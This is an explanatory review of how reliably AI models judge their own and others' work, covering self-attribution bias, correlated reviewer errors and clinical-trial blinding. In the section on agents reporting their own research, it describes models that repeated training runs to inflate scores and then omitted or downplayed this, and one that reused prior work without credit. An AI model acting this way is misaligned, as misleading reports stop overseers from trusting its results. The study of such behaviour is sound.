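All of these runs had bad results and a pair that was responsible for the first decision. Without runs in which the pair had inherited that decision, we can't tell whether responsibility mattered. Two equals might simply agree on one division and put nearly everything into it. The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that the consumer division's average share was 46.2% with one decider and 99.2% with equals, exactly the same as the escalation rates. Two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would have an overall average of about 73%, but the paper reports 48.7%. The difference between the groups may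 be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated with the missing conditions before anyone relies on it.

In another experiment, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years. The character owned stock options tied to the division, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

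The model hadn't made an earlier decision, so it had no commitment of its own to escalate. The researchers compared its choices with an even split, not with those of a model playing an executive with no personal stake. The stock options also gave the character a financial reason to support the division. The result shows that o4-mini will act out a conflict of interest when the prompt describes one, which is a different problem from misjudging its own work.

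The results of an advisory version of the task are another reason for caution. o4-mini supported an executive's plan to move money away from a recovering division in 85.8% of runs, but supported a plan to move money away from a failing division in only 12.6%. The paper describes this behaviour as rational, but a sensible adviser would do the opposite, so the scenario or the scoring may not have worked as intended.

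Other findings also fit poorly with escalation. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research by Khullar and colleagues, reports that models forced to click a phishing link then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The models had not chosen to click, so they had no decision to defend.

Models also respond to criticism differently from the people in Schultze and colleagues' experiments, who gave critical reports too little weight. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as the evidence justified. For example, if it was 75% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, its confidence should have fallen to about 56%, but a fall 2.6 times as large would take it to about 26%. Gemma also overreacted when it could see its answer, after Kumaran and colleagues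 adjusted for the extra confidence it gained from seeing it.

The same model can therefore approve its own faulty patch and then abandon a correct one as soon as someone objects. Its reversal is not good evidence that the objection was right.

Self-attribution bias and escalation may still have something in common, but these experiments don't show that models defend a decision because they are responsible for it. A narrower explanation fits better, which is that a model gives too much weight to its own earlier turns as evidence about what is true or safe. In the investment task, the prompt explicitly describes the bad results, so the model can respond to them. In a code review, the model has to find the fault first, and it may search less thoroughly if an earlier turn treats the code as finished.

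### Agents that report on their own research

Most of these experiments involve one short task, such as a patch or a choice between two numbers. Agents now do research projects that require many experiments, and then write the report themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such a project by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors to invent a new way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

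Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and its improvement seemed to come from copying older methods. Fable's technique produced no improvement.

Fable and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs, which increases the chance that one run will score well through luck. Their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. But its report mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report didn't mention them at all.

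Both reports also described the new methods in detail, even though the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say that the reports misled readers by leaving things out, without saying anything directly untrue.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably learned about the human method in training. It scored higher by partly rebuilding that method, but didn't mention it or say that its work drew on earlier research.

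Epoch's setup is closer to real work than rating a single patch, but we can't tell how much the shared conversation contributed to the models' leniency, because Epoch didn't have the same models assess the finished experiments in fresh sessions. Rewards during training may also have taught the models to present weak results as successes.

In the case of the repeated runs, the two models had recognised the problem and then left it out or played it down, so their judgement probably hadn't failed. A model with self-attribution bias instead rates a bad result too highly. Even an impartial fresh reviewer could not have learned about the extra runs from Sol's report alone, and would also have needed the records of the experiments.

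## What a fresh session or a different model adds

A fresh session separates the reviewer from the conversation that produced the work, which should reduce self-attribution bias. Using a different model also separates the reviewer from the training that produced the mistakes, so it should reduce self-preference as well and catch errors that the builder would overlook in any session. In experiments, both have helped less than this reasoning suggests.

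### Reviewing once, twice or in a fresh session

Song compared four ways of asking Claude Opus 4.6 to review the 30 artifacts with 150 planted errors mentioned earlier. Claude had also written the artifacts. It reviewed them once or twice in the session that produced them, and in fresh sessions with or without the user's original request. Song ran each version three times and scored the reviews with F1, which combines two rates:

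- precision = share of the reported problems that match a planted error
- recall = share of the planted errors that the reviewer reported, or 1 − miss rate
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, suppose an artifact has five planted errors and a reviewer reports eight problems, two of which match planted errors. Precision is 25%, recall is 40% and F1 is about 31%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging everything, because the false reports would lower precision.

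| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, artifact and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session with only the artifact scored about seven points higher than a second review in the original session, a gap that would be rare if the two methods were equally good (p = 0.004). It scored only 1.5 points higher than a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The single review found slightly more errors but also raised more false alarms.

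Second reviews may have scored low partly because Song prompted Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. Claude may have stretched to find new problems, or left out real errors because they were already on its first list.

### Weaknesses in the fresh-session experiment

Song, who works alone, withdrew some of the paper's original claims after checking the records. In one of the three runs of single reviews in the original session, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song couldn't confirm that Claude had written them, so Song dropped the run. The fresh session's lead over a single review would have been statistically significant if that run had been included.

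Fresh sessions came first only in the first run, not in all three as the paper's original version said. The remaining records for these reviews contain no raw model output, so nobody can check them fully.

The scoring was also rough. A program matched the reported problems to the planted errors, and it could credit a reviewer who named the right line but described the wrong fault. If a reviewer found a genuine error that Song hadn't planted, the program counted it as a false alarm. It also compared the reviews with descriptions in Korean, although many fresh-session reviews were in English, so it may have given those reviews too little credit.

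Song also used the method on the paper itself. One fresh session found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one found 10 more in the references, including invented co-authors. The published version still attributed figures to Tsui that Tsui had never reported. A reviewer would have had to open Tsui's paper to find that error, and would have needed the results of each run to find the false claim about the three runs.

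### Why the conversation made so little difference

Khullar and colleagues found much larger effects of reviewing in the same conversation, but mostly for work the model had just generated, which is the most likely reason for the difference.

In Song's experiment, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up with the same artifacts, gives the intended prompts, in which the user pastes the faulty artifact into a new message, even in the original session. If the sessions followed these prompts, Claude was reviewing text from the user that contained errors it had not made in that conversation. In the original session, the original version was still in its context window and may have helped it notice the changes, much as writers noticed when a computer had replaced words in their own passages.

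The tasks also differed. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or an approval, which a model can give without checking closely. Song asked for a list of errors, and that request may itself prompt the model to look for them.

Song's task was also much harder. Claude missed more than 70% of the errors in every condition, so the conversation could not worsen its performance as much as it could in the SWE-bench experiment by Khullar and colleagues.

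Song's result is therefore weak evidence against using fresh sessions to catch mistakes that a model makes naturally. Fresh sessions still seem sensible when a model's rating decides whether its own recent work goes ahead.

### Adding a different model

In the follow-up, Song had three other models review the same artifacts: GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. The main comparison used two reviews per artifact, each in a fresh session without the original request.

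One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but it doesn't show that combining different models caused the improvement. In the run that produced the 56.7% figure, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 of the 150 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews combined.

A fairer test of variety compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts with complete data, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference is 4.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −2.1 to 10.3, so the mixed pair may have no advantage.

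The headline figures are also the highest Song obtained. Depending on which runs Song combined, the mixed pair found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

Still, the models found somewhat different errors. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found.

| Pair of reviews | Average overlap |
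|---|---|
| Claude in its original session and in a fresh session | 59.9% |
| Claude in two fresh sessions | 52.2% |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 46.1% |
| Claude in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% |

Moving Claude to a fresh session apparently did little to change which errors it found. Changing the model had more effect, although the overlap between two reviewers' findings also falls when one of them finds fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overlap with Claude, but its F1 was 24.0% to 27.0%, no better than Claude's single review in the original session.

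Outside models can also introduce errors of their own. About 9% of their false alarms seemed to come from gaps or biases in the reviewing model's training, most often when it reported that a feature or tool specific to Claude didn't exist. Song identified these cases by keyword, so the share is approximate.

### How correlated errors limit a second review

A second reviewer is useful only if it catches faults that the first one misses. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, the chance that both miss a fault is:

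P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is the chance that both reviewers would miss the fault if their errors were independent. The second term adds the effect of correlated errors. The correlation ρ is 0 if one reviewer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and 1 if they always miss the same faults.

Suppose each reviewer misses 30 of 100 faults. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 9 faults (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), and the second reviewer would catch 21 of the 30 that the first missed. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss about 22 (0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 ≈ 0.22), and the second reviewer would catch only about 8 of those 30.

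Song's counts give a correlation of about 0.31 between Claude's misses and GPT-5.4's. In the headline run, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. They both missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent.

### Programs written separately

Builders can make correlated errors without shared training or contact with each other. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method in which separate programmers write the same program and a vote among the results decides the output. Engineers had assumed such programs would rarely fail on the same input.

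Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. The researchers ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and another 17 worked on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

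Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that debugging and testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If review works in the same way, a second reviewer is left with the faults that most reviewers would miss.

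*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents. Agents running on models from several companies produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the task required. The two circles are not always the same.

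Using a different agent often didn't help. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. The highest number of failures fell from 10,469 for a single program to 419 for a group of three. Voting could override the rare program that failed far more often than the rest, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

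### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

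Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that gave the right answer would be marked as making the same error. The chance figures also assume that models are equally likely to pick each wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overrating can occur without any preference for another model's style, unlike the family preference described earlier.

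More recent models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

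Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between LLM judges that had to pick the better of two answers. They also calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Their votes therefore provided as much evidence as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. This figure doesn't predict how accurate the panel will be.

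Using judges from different companies gave almost no extra independence. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and small open-weight models, it was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel of 11 was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%. On a harder set of pairs about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

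The benefit of adding more judges is also limited. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be cases where models use a word such as "contradiction" differently from most people.

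Models seem to share fewer errors when they check an agent's work against a list of criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on the coding tasks, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

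A small overlap doesn't prove that errors are independent, however. If two judges each got 20% of their verdicts wrong, independent errors would overlap by about 11% on Song's measure. The reported figures could therefore reflect some correlation, but probably much less than Hossain and colleagues found.

### Choosing which model reviews

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. It calculated how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. For example, if 60% of a solver's answers are right but 75% of those the checker accepts are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

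Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model in another family check them. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers resembled their own. Differences in ability may explain some of the benefit, though. When a strong model checks other families' answers, many come from weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot and whose accuracy has more room to rise. Some strong models also check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer mistakes for a separate check to find.

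A reviewer from another model family can make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs, then either the same model or the other one reviewed each draft and could change it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
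| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

Claude wrote stronger drafts than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's drafts improved after review by either model, and most of the gain came from being reviewed at all. Claude's drafts got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, mainly because GPT-5.5 broke programs that already worked. A developer could avoid much of this damage by having the reviewer report problems without changing the code and testing each proposed fix.

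Before choosing a reviewer, a developer could collect faults that the writing model has made in real work and count how many each candidate catches. For a pair of reviewers, the most useful number is how many faults both miss. A weak model may catch few of the writing model's faults even if its own errors are very different, and a strong model from another company may also miss many of them.

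## Hiding from evaluators who made the work

A developer who has no suitable outside reviewer, or who wants the opinion of someone who knows the system, can still hide facts from the evaluator that might sway the verdict. *Blinding* means hiding an item's maker, or the condition it came from, from the person evaluating it. Medical researchers have used blinding for decades and have tried to measure what happens without it.

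### How an adjudication committee works

In many clinical trials the doctors treating the patients know who received which treatment. An adjudication committee is a panel that classifies patients' outcomes from records, usually without knowing their treatment. In a trial of a drug to prevent strokes, it might work like this:

1. A hospital doctor reports that a patient may have had a stroke.
2. Staff prepare a file with the brain scan, test results and notes on the symptoms.
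3. They remove anything that reveals the treatment, such as the drug's name or a side effect that only one drug causes.
4. Two or more specialists read the file separately and decide whether the patient had a stroke, using a written definition.
5. If they disagree, they discuss the case or a senior member decides.

The committee's verdict usually replaces the hospital doctor's in the analysis, according to Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (2022). This replacement should reduce bias, because the specialists don't know which verdict would favour the new drug. It should also reduce inconsistency, because one small group applies the same definition to every patient.

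But a committee has less information than a doctor at the bedside. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* points out that central assessors improve a trial only if they misclassify fewer outcomes than the hospital's own assessors would.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome for nearly all the same patients. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

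The researchers calculated each trial's odds ratio twice, once from each set of verdicts. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. The odds ratio is the odds in the group that received the new treatment divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the new treatment. They then compared the two results:

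ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

The average was 0.64. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51. Suppose treatment failed in 50 of 100 control patients. An odds ratio of 0.80 then means about 44 failures per 100 patients on the new treatment, while 0.51 means about 34, which would make a modest benefit look large.

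The average is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.43 to 0.96, and the ratios for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 to correct other trials, because assessors' hopes and expectations differ between trials.

| Group | Failures found by blinded assessors | Failures found by unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
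| Control | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, but about twice as lenient towards the new treatment. Equal leniency would largely cancel out when researchers compare the groups, but the extra leniency biases the comparison in favour of the new treatment.

In the median trial, reclassifying 3% of the patients would have eliminated this bias, so someone who spot-checked a few dozen verdicts could easily conclude that the unblinded assessors were reliable.

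The review also tested whether assessors who were more involved in a trial were more biased. Two researchers read the trial reports with the relevant results blanked out and scored how involved each unblinded assessor had been. The scores were not clearly related to the size of the bias (p = 0.60). Knowing the treatment may be enough to sway an assessor who had little other part in the trial. But 21 trials are too few to rule out an effect of involvement, and a published report gives only a rough idea of how much an assessor wanted the treatment to work.

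Hróbjartsson's group found that unblinded assessors also exaggerated benefits for other kinds of outcome. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, the exaggeration was 0.23 standard deviations on measurement scales, and the corresponding ratio for the time until an event was 0.73.

### Why comparisons between trials can disagree

Few trials use both kinds of assessor, so most researchers compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't. The largest careful attempt is the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, by Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2020). It compared 397 trials on outcomes that depend on an assessor's judgement, matching each with others of similar treatments. The ratio was 1.01, so on average the unblinded trials didn't report larger benefits.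 The researchers had not expected this, and the result was no different for the most subjective outcomes.

Three years later, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled earlier research of both kinds and found that unblinded assessors probably do exaggerate benefits, though less than the 2012 review suggested. In cancer research, *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared hospital doctors who knew the treatment with central reviewers of the same patients and found almost no difference.

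| Review | Comparison | Ratio | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Same patients | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Same patients | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Funada and colleagues, time until the cancer grew or the patient died | Same patients | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Funada and colleagues, tumour shrinkage | Same patients | 1.00 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
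| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

Pitre and colleagues also give a figure of 1.04 for between-trial comparisons that adjust for other differences. It comes from a single study with the same number of trials as MetaBLIND, so it is almost certainly MetaBLIND's own result rather than independent confirmation.

Comparisons between trials can hide a real bias because blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits, for example because patients stick to the treatment less closely. If unblinded assessors multiply the odds ratio by 0.85 and everyday conditions multiply it by 1.18, the two effects cancel out and the comparison shows no bias. Researchers may also misjudge which trials were blinded, since many reports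 describe blinding vaguely, and such mistakes pull the ratio of odds ratios between unblinded and blinded trials towards 1.

Comparisons within a trial avoid most of these problems, but the trials that make them may be unusual. Researchers might pay for two sets of assessors mainly when they already suspect bias. In the 2012 review, 17 of the 21 outcomes scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for subjectivity. The two assessors also often differed in more than blinding. For example, one might examine a wound directly while the other saw a photograph.

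The cancer results show that a comparison within trials doesn't always find a large bias. Measuring a tumour on a scan against published criteria leaves less room for an assessor's hopes to affect the result than judging whether a patient seems better. The true bias may be larger than Funada and colleagues found, because many trials that used both kinds of assessor published only one set of results. Only 62% reported both sets for the time until the cancer grew, and only 54% did for tumour shrinkage.

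The evidence suggests that unblinded assessment causes a large bias in some trials and very little in many others. Subjective outcomes and hopeful assessors seem the likely causes, but no review has shown clearly which trials are at risk. Blinding an assessor is still worth doing because it usually costs little compared with running the trial.

### Bias that enters before the committee sees the file

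A blinded committee can pass on bias already present in the material it reviews. In *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014) give the example of a researcher who knows a patient's treatment and writes the summary for the committee. The researcher may play down some symptoms and stress others, so the committee judges a slanted account.

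Some events never reach the committee. Godolphin and colleagues found that in some stroke trials, committees review only the events that hospital doctors report, while in others they also review a sample of the remaining patients, or all of them. Suppose 100 patients have strokes and the doctors report 80 of them, along with 10 false alarms. A committee that sees only the reports and judges every one correctly will remove the 10 false alarms, but it never sees the 20 unreported strokes, so the miss rate stays at 20%.

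Godolphin and colleagues cite a Cochrane review of 47 trials that seems to count against committees. Using the committee's verdicts instead of the hospital doctors' made no difference on average (a ratio of 1.00). This may be because the doctors were unbiased, and in some trials they, like the committee, didn't know which treatment patients received. But a committee that sees only what doctors report would tend to agree with them even if they were biased. Hróbjartsson and colleagues left such committees out of their review partly for this reason.

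Committees are also fairly expensive. In nine stroke trials, they cost between about £2,700 and £136,000, or roughly £2,300 for each verdict they corrected. But Godolphin and colleagues' simulations of five trials suggest that misclassifying as few as 2% to 6% of patients in one treatment's favour could change a trial's result.

Harms can go unrecorded when the people treating patients know which treatment they are giving. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no difference in reported harms between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors. But after the researchers removed trials with no harmful events, the odds ratio for harm was about a third lower in trials where care providers knew the treatment. Perhaps these providers recorded fewer side effects of the new drug, leaving fewer for assessors to find. As with MetaBLIND, other differences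 between the trials could also explain this.

When blinding is impossible, researchers can change what they measure. Kahan and colleagues describe a British trial of blood transfusion for patients with bleeding in the gut, in which everyone at a hospital knew its transfusion policy. Doctors often diagnose further bleeding from symptoms such as vomiting blood, which leaves room for judgement. The trial counted further bleeding only if an internal examination, a scan or surgery showed it. This measure was more objective, but it could miss bleeding in patients too ill for those procedures.

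In a second trial, the outcome was whether the doctor decided to drain more fluid from a patient's chest. The doctor could decide alone only if an X-ray showed fluid in at least a third of the space around the lung. Otherwise, the doctor and a colleague who didn't know the original treatment had to agree, and the chief investigator, who didn't know it either, settled any dispute.

Many trials take no such precautions, or don't report them. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 125 trials from 2010 in which some participants or staff knew the treatment and somebody had to assess the outcome. Only 26% reported blinding the assessor. The figure was 71% when the assessor had no other contact with the patients and 24% when the assessor was a doctor or carer. Practice may be better in newer psychology trials.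 *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a 2026 review, found that 44 of 52 trials reported blinded assessors, though some didn't explain how they kept the assessors blinded.

### Blinding people who evaluate an AI system

Suppose a company has changed its customer service assistant to give fewer wrong answers about refunds and wants to know whether the change worked. If the engineers who made the change pick out the failures and describe them to reviewers, the reviewers will be judging from slanted evidence. A program could instead collect the full record of every test conversation, or of all the reported failures plus a random sample of the rest.

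Somebody outside the engineering team would then remove the following details and shuffle the old and new assistants' conversations together:

- the author, including names in comments and file histories
- the version, including dates and model names
- the expected result, such as a note that the new release should fix the problem
- differences in style that don't affect the quality of the answer, such as a new greeting

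The company should hide its prediction about the result from reviewers, but they still need to see the refund policy because they can't recognise a wrong answer without it. Two reviewers would judge each conversation separately and record their verdicts before anyone reveals which version produced it.

An engineer who built the assistant could take part in this. She would recognise the system, but she might not be able to tell which version she was reading, so she couldn't easily favour the new one. The blinding fails if reviewers can recognise the new version, perhaps because it answers in numbered steps. The company can check by asking reviewers to guess the version after each verdict. If they guess right much more often than chance, the results should be treated with more caution. Kahan, Rehal and Cro note that researchers rarely test whether the blinding in medical trials worked.

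The company can't hide everything from her. If it asks her to judge one design rather than compare versions, she knows whose design it is. She also remembers the decisions behind it and how she interpreted the refund policy. If she misread the policy, she will approve answers that follow her misreading, no matter which labels the company removes.

In that case the company can do what the transfusion trial did and leave less to her judgement. It could ask her whether the refund amount in an answer matched one that a colleague had worked out from the policy, instead of whether the answer was misleading. But this narrower question would miss an answer that gave the right amount and the wrong deadline.

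### Telling a model whose work it is judging

Hiding the author from a language model is easier, because a model in a fresh session has no memory of writing the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label alone changes a model's ratings.

The researchers wanted material without a recognisable writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, and repeated this 30 times. The models wrote no stories, so every selection consisted of sentences that someone else had written. All ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities.

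Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. When they also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the difference was 0.003 points. Each model tended to choose recognisable kinds of story ideas, but that wasn't enough to make it favour its own selections.

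In the second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally. They showed each selection twice, once labeled as the judge's own and once as another language model's.

| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled the judge's own | Average score when labelled another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
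| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the average score by 0.43 points, while the real source made no detectable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the other.

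Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals and found that the effect of the "own" label varied by criterion. The label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and novelty and excitement scores by similar amounts, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

Neither task has correct answers, so the experiments show that labels change scores, but not whether labels make a judge miss more real faults or get worse at telling good work from bad.

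These results are compatible with the weak effect of stated authorship that Khullar and colleagues found in fresh sessions. Khullar and colleagues considered a shift of half a point weak compared with the effect of the model's own earlier turn, and both shifts that Chae and colleagues found are smaller than that. Chae and colleagues could detect a small shift because they collected thousands of ratings of closely matched items.

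The task may also affect how much a label sways a judge. When two sets of story ideas seem equally good, a label can decide which one the judge prefers, but a security flaw in a patch is evidence that should outweigh a label. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, where naming the writers slightly weakened self-preference, the judges saw the names of real models. Those models also have reputations, so a judge might give a famous rival a higher score.

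Removing labels is therefore sensible and costs almost nothing, but it will mostly affect close decisions.

### Disguising the writing itself

A judge may recognise its own text without a label. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to prevent this by changing the text. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their choices. Each model then judged its own answers against a rival's. The most important cases were those where the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

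Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. People who compared 500 original and altered answers found no difference in quality. After the change, judges whose own answer was wrong chose the rival's correct answer somewhat more often. The table shows results for four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Chose the correct answer before | After changing two words | Change in accuracy over all pairs |
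|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1% |

The last column is the better guide to whether the disguise helps, because it includes the cases where the judge's own answer was right. Anything that weakens a judge's preference for its own answer will help when that answer is wrong but hurt when it is right. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, mostly by small amounts. It fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which had one of the strongest tendencies to stick to its own wrong answers.

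Most of these judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. Some of those choices were probably due to weak judging rather than self-preference. Mahbub and Feng didn't subtract the baseline that Roytburg and colleagues use to separate the two.

They then tried a more thorough disguise, in which each judge rewrote the rival's answer in its own words so that both answers would have the same style. This made the judges choose their own wrong answers more often. With no difference in style left, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with.

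Style still mattered. When Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct choice with the judge's writing, and the judge's wrong choice with the rival's writing, the three larger models in the main experiment became more likely to pick the correct choice. These models seem to favour both their own wording and their own opinions, and a disguise can change only the wording.

The method gave mixed results for code. Mahbub and Feng used another model to restyle programs and discarded the 2% whose output changed. After restyling, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in comparing its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-4o rose from 39% to 50%. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the same comparison stayed at 37%.

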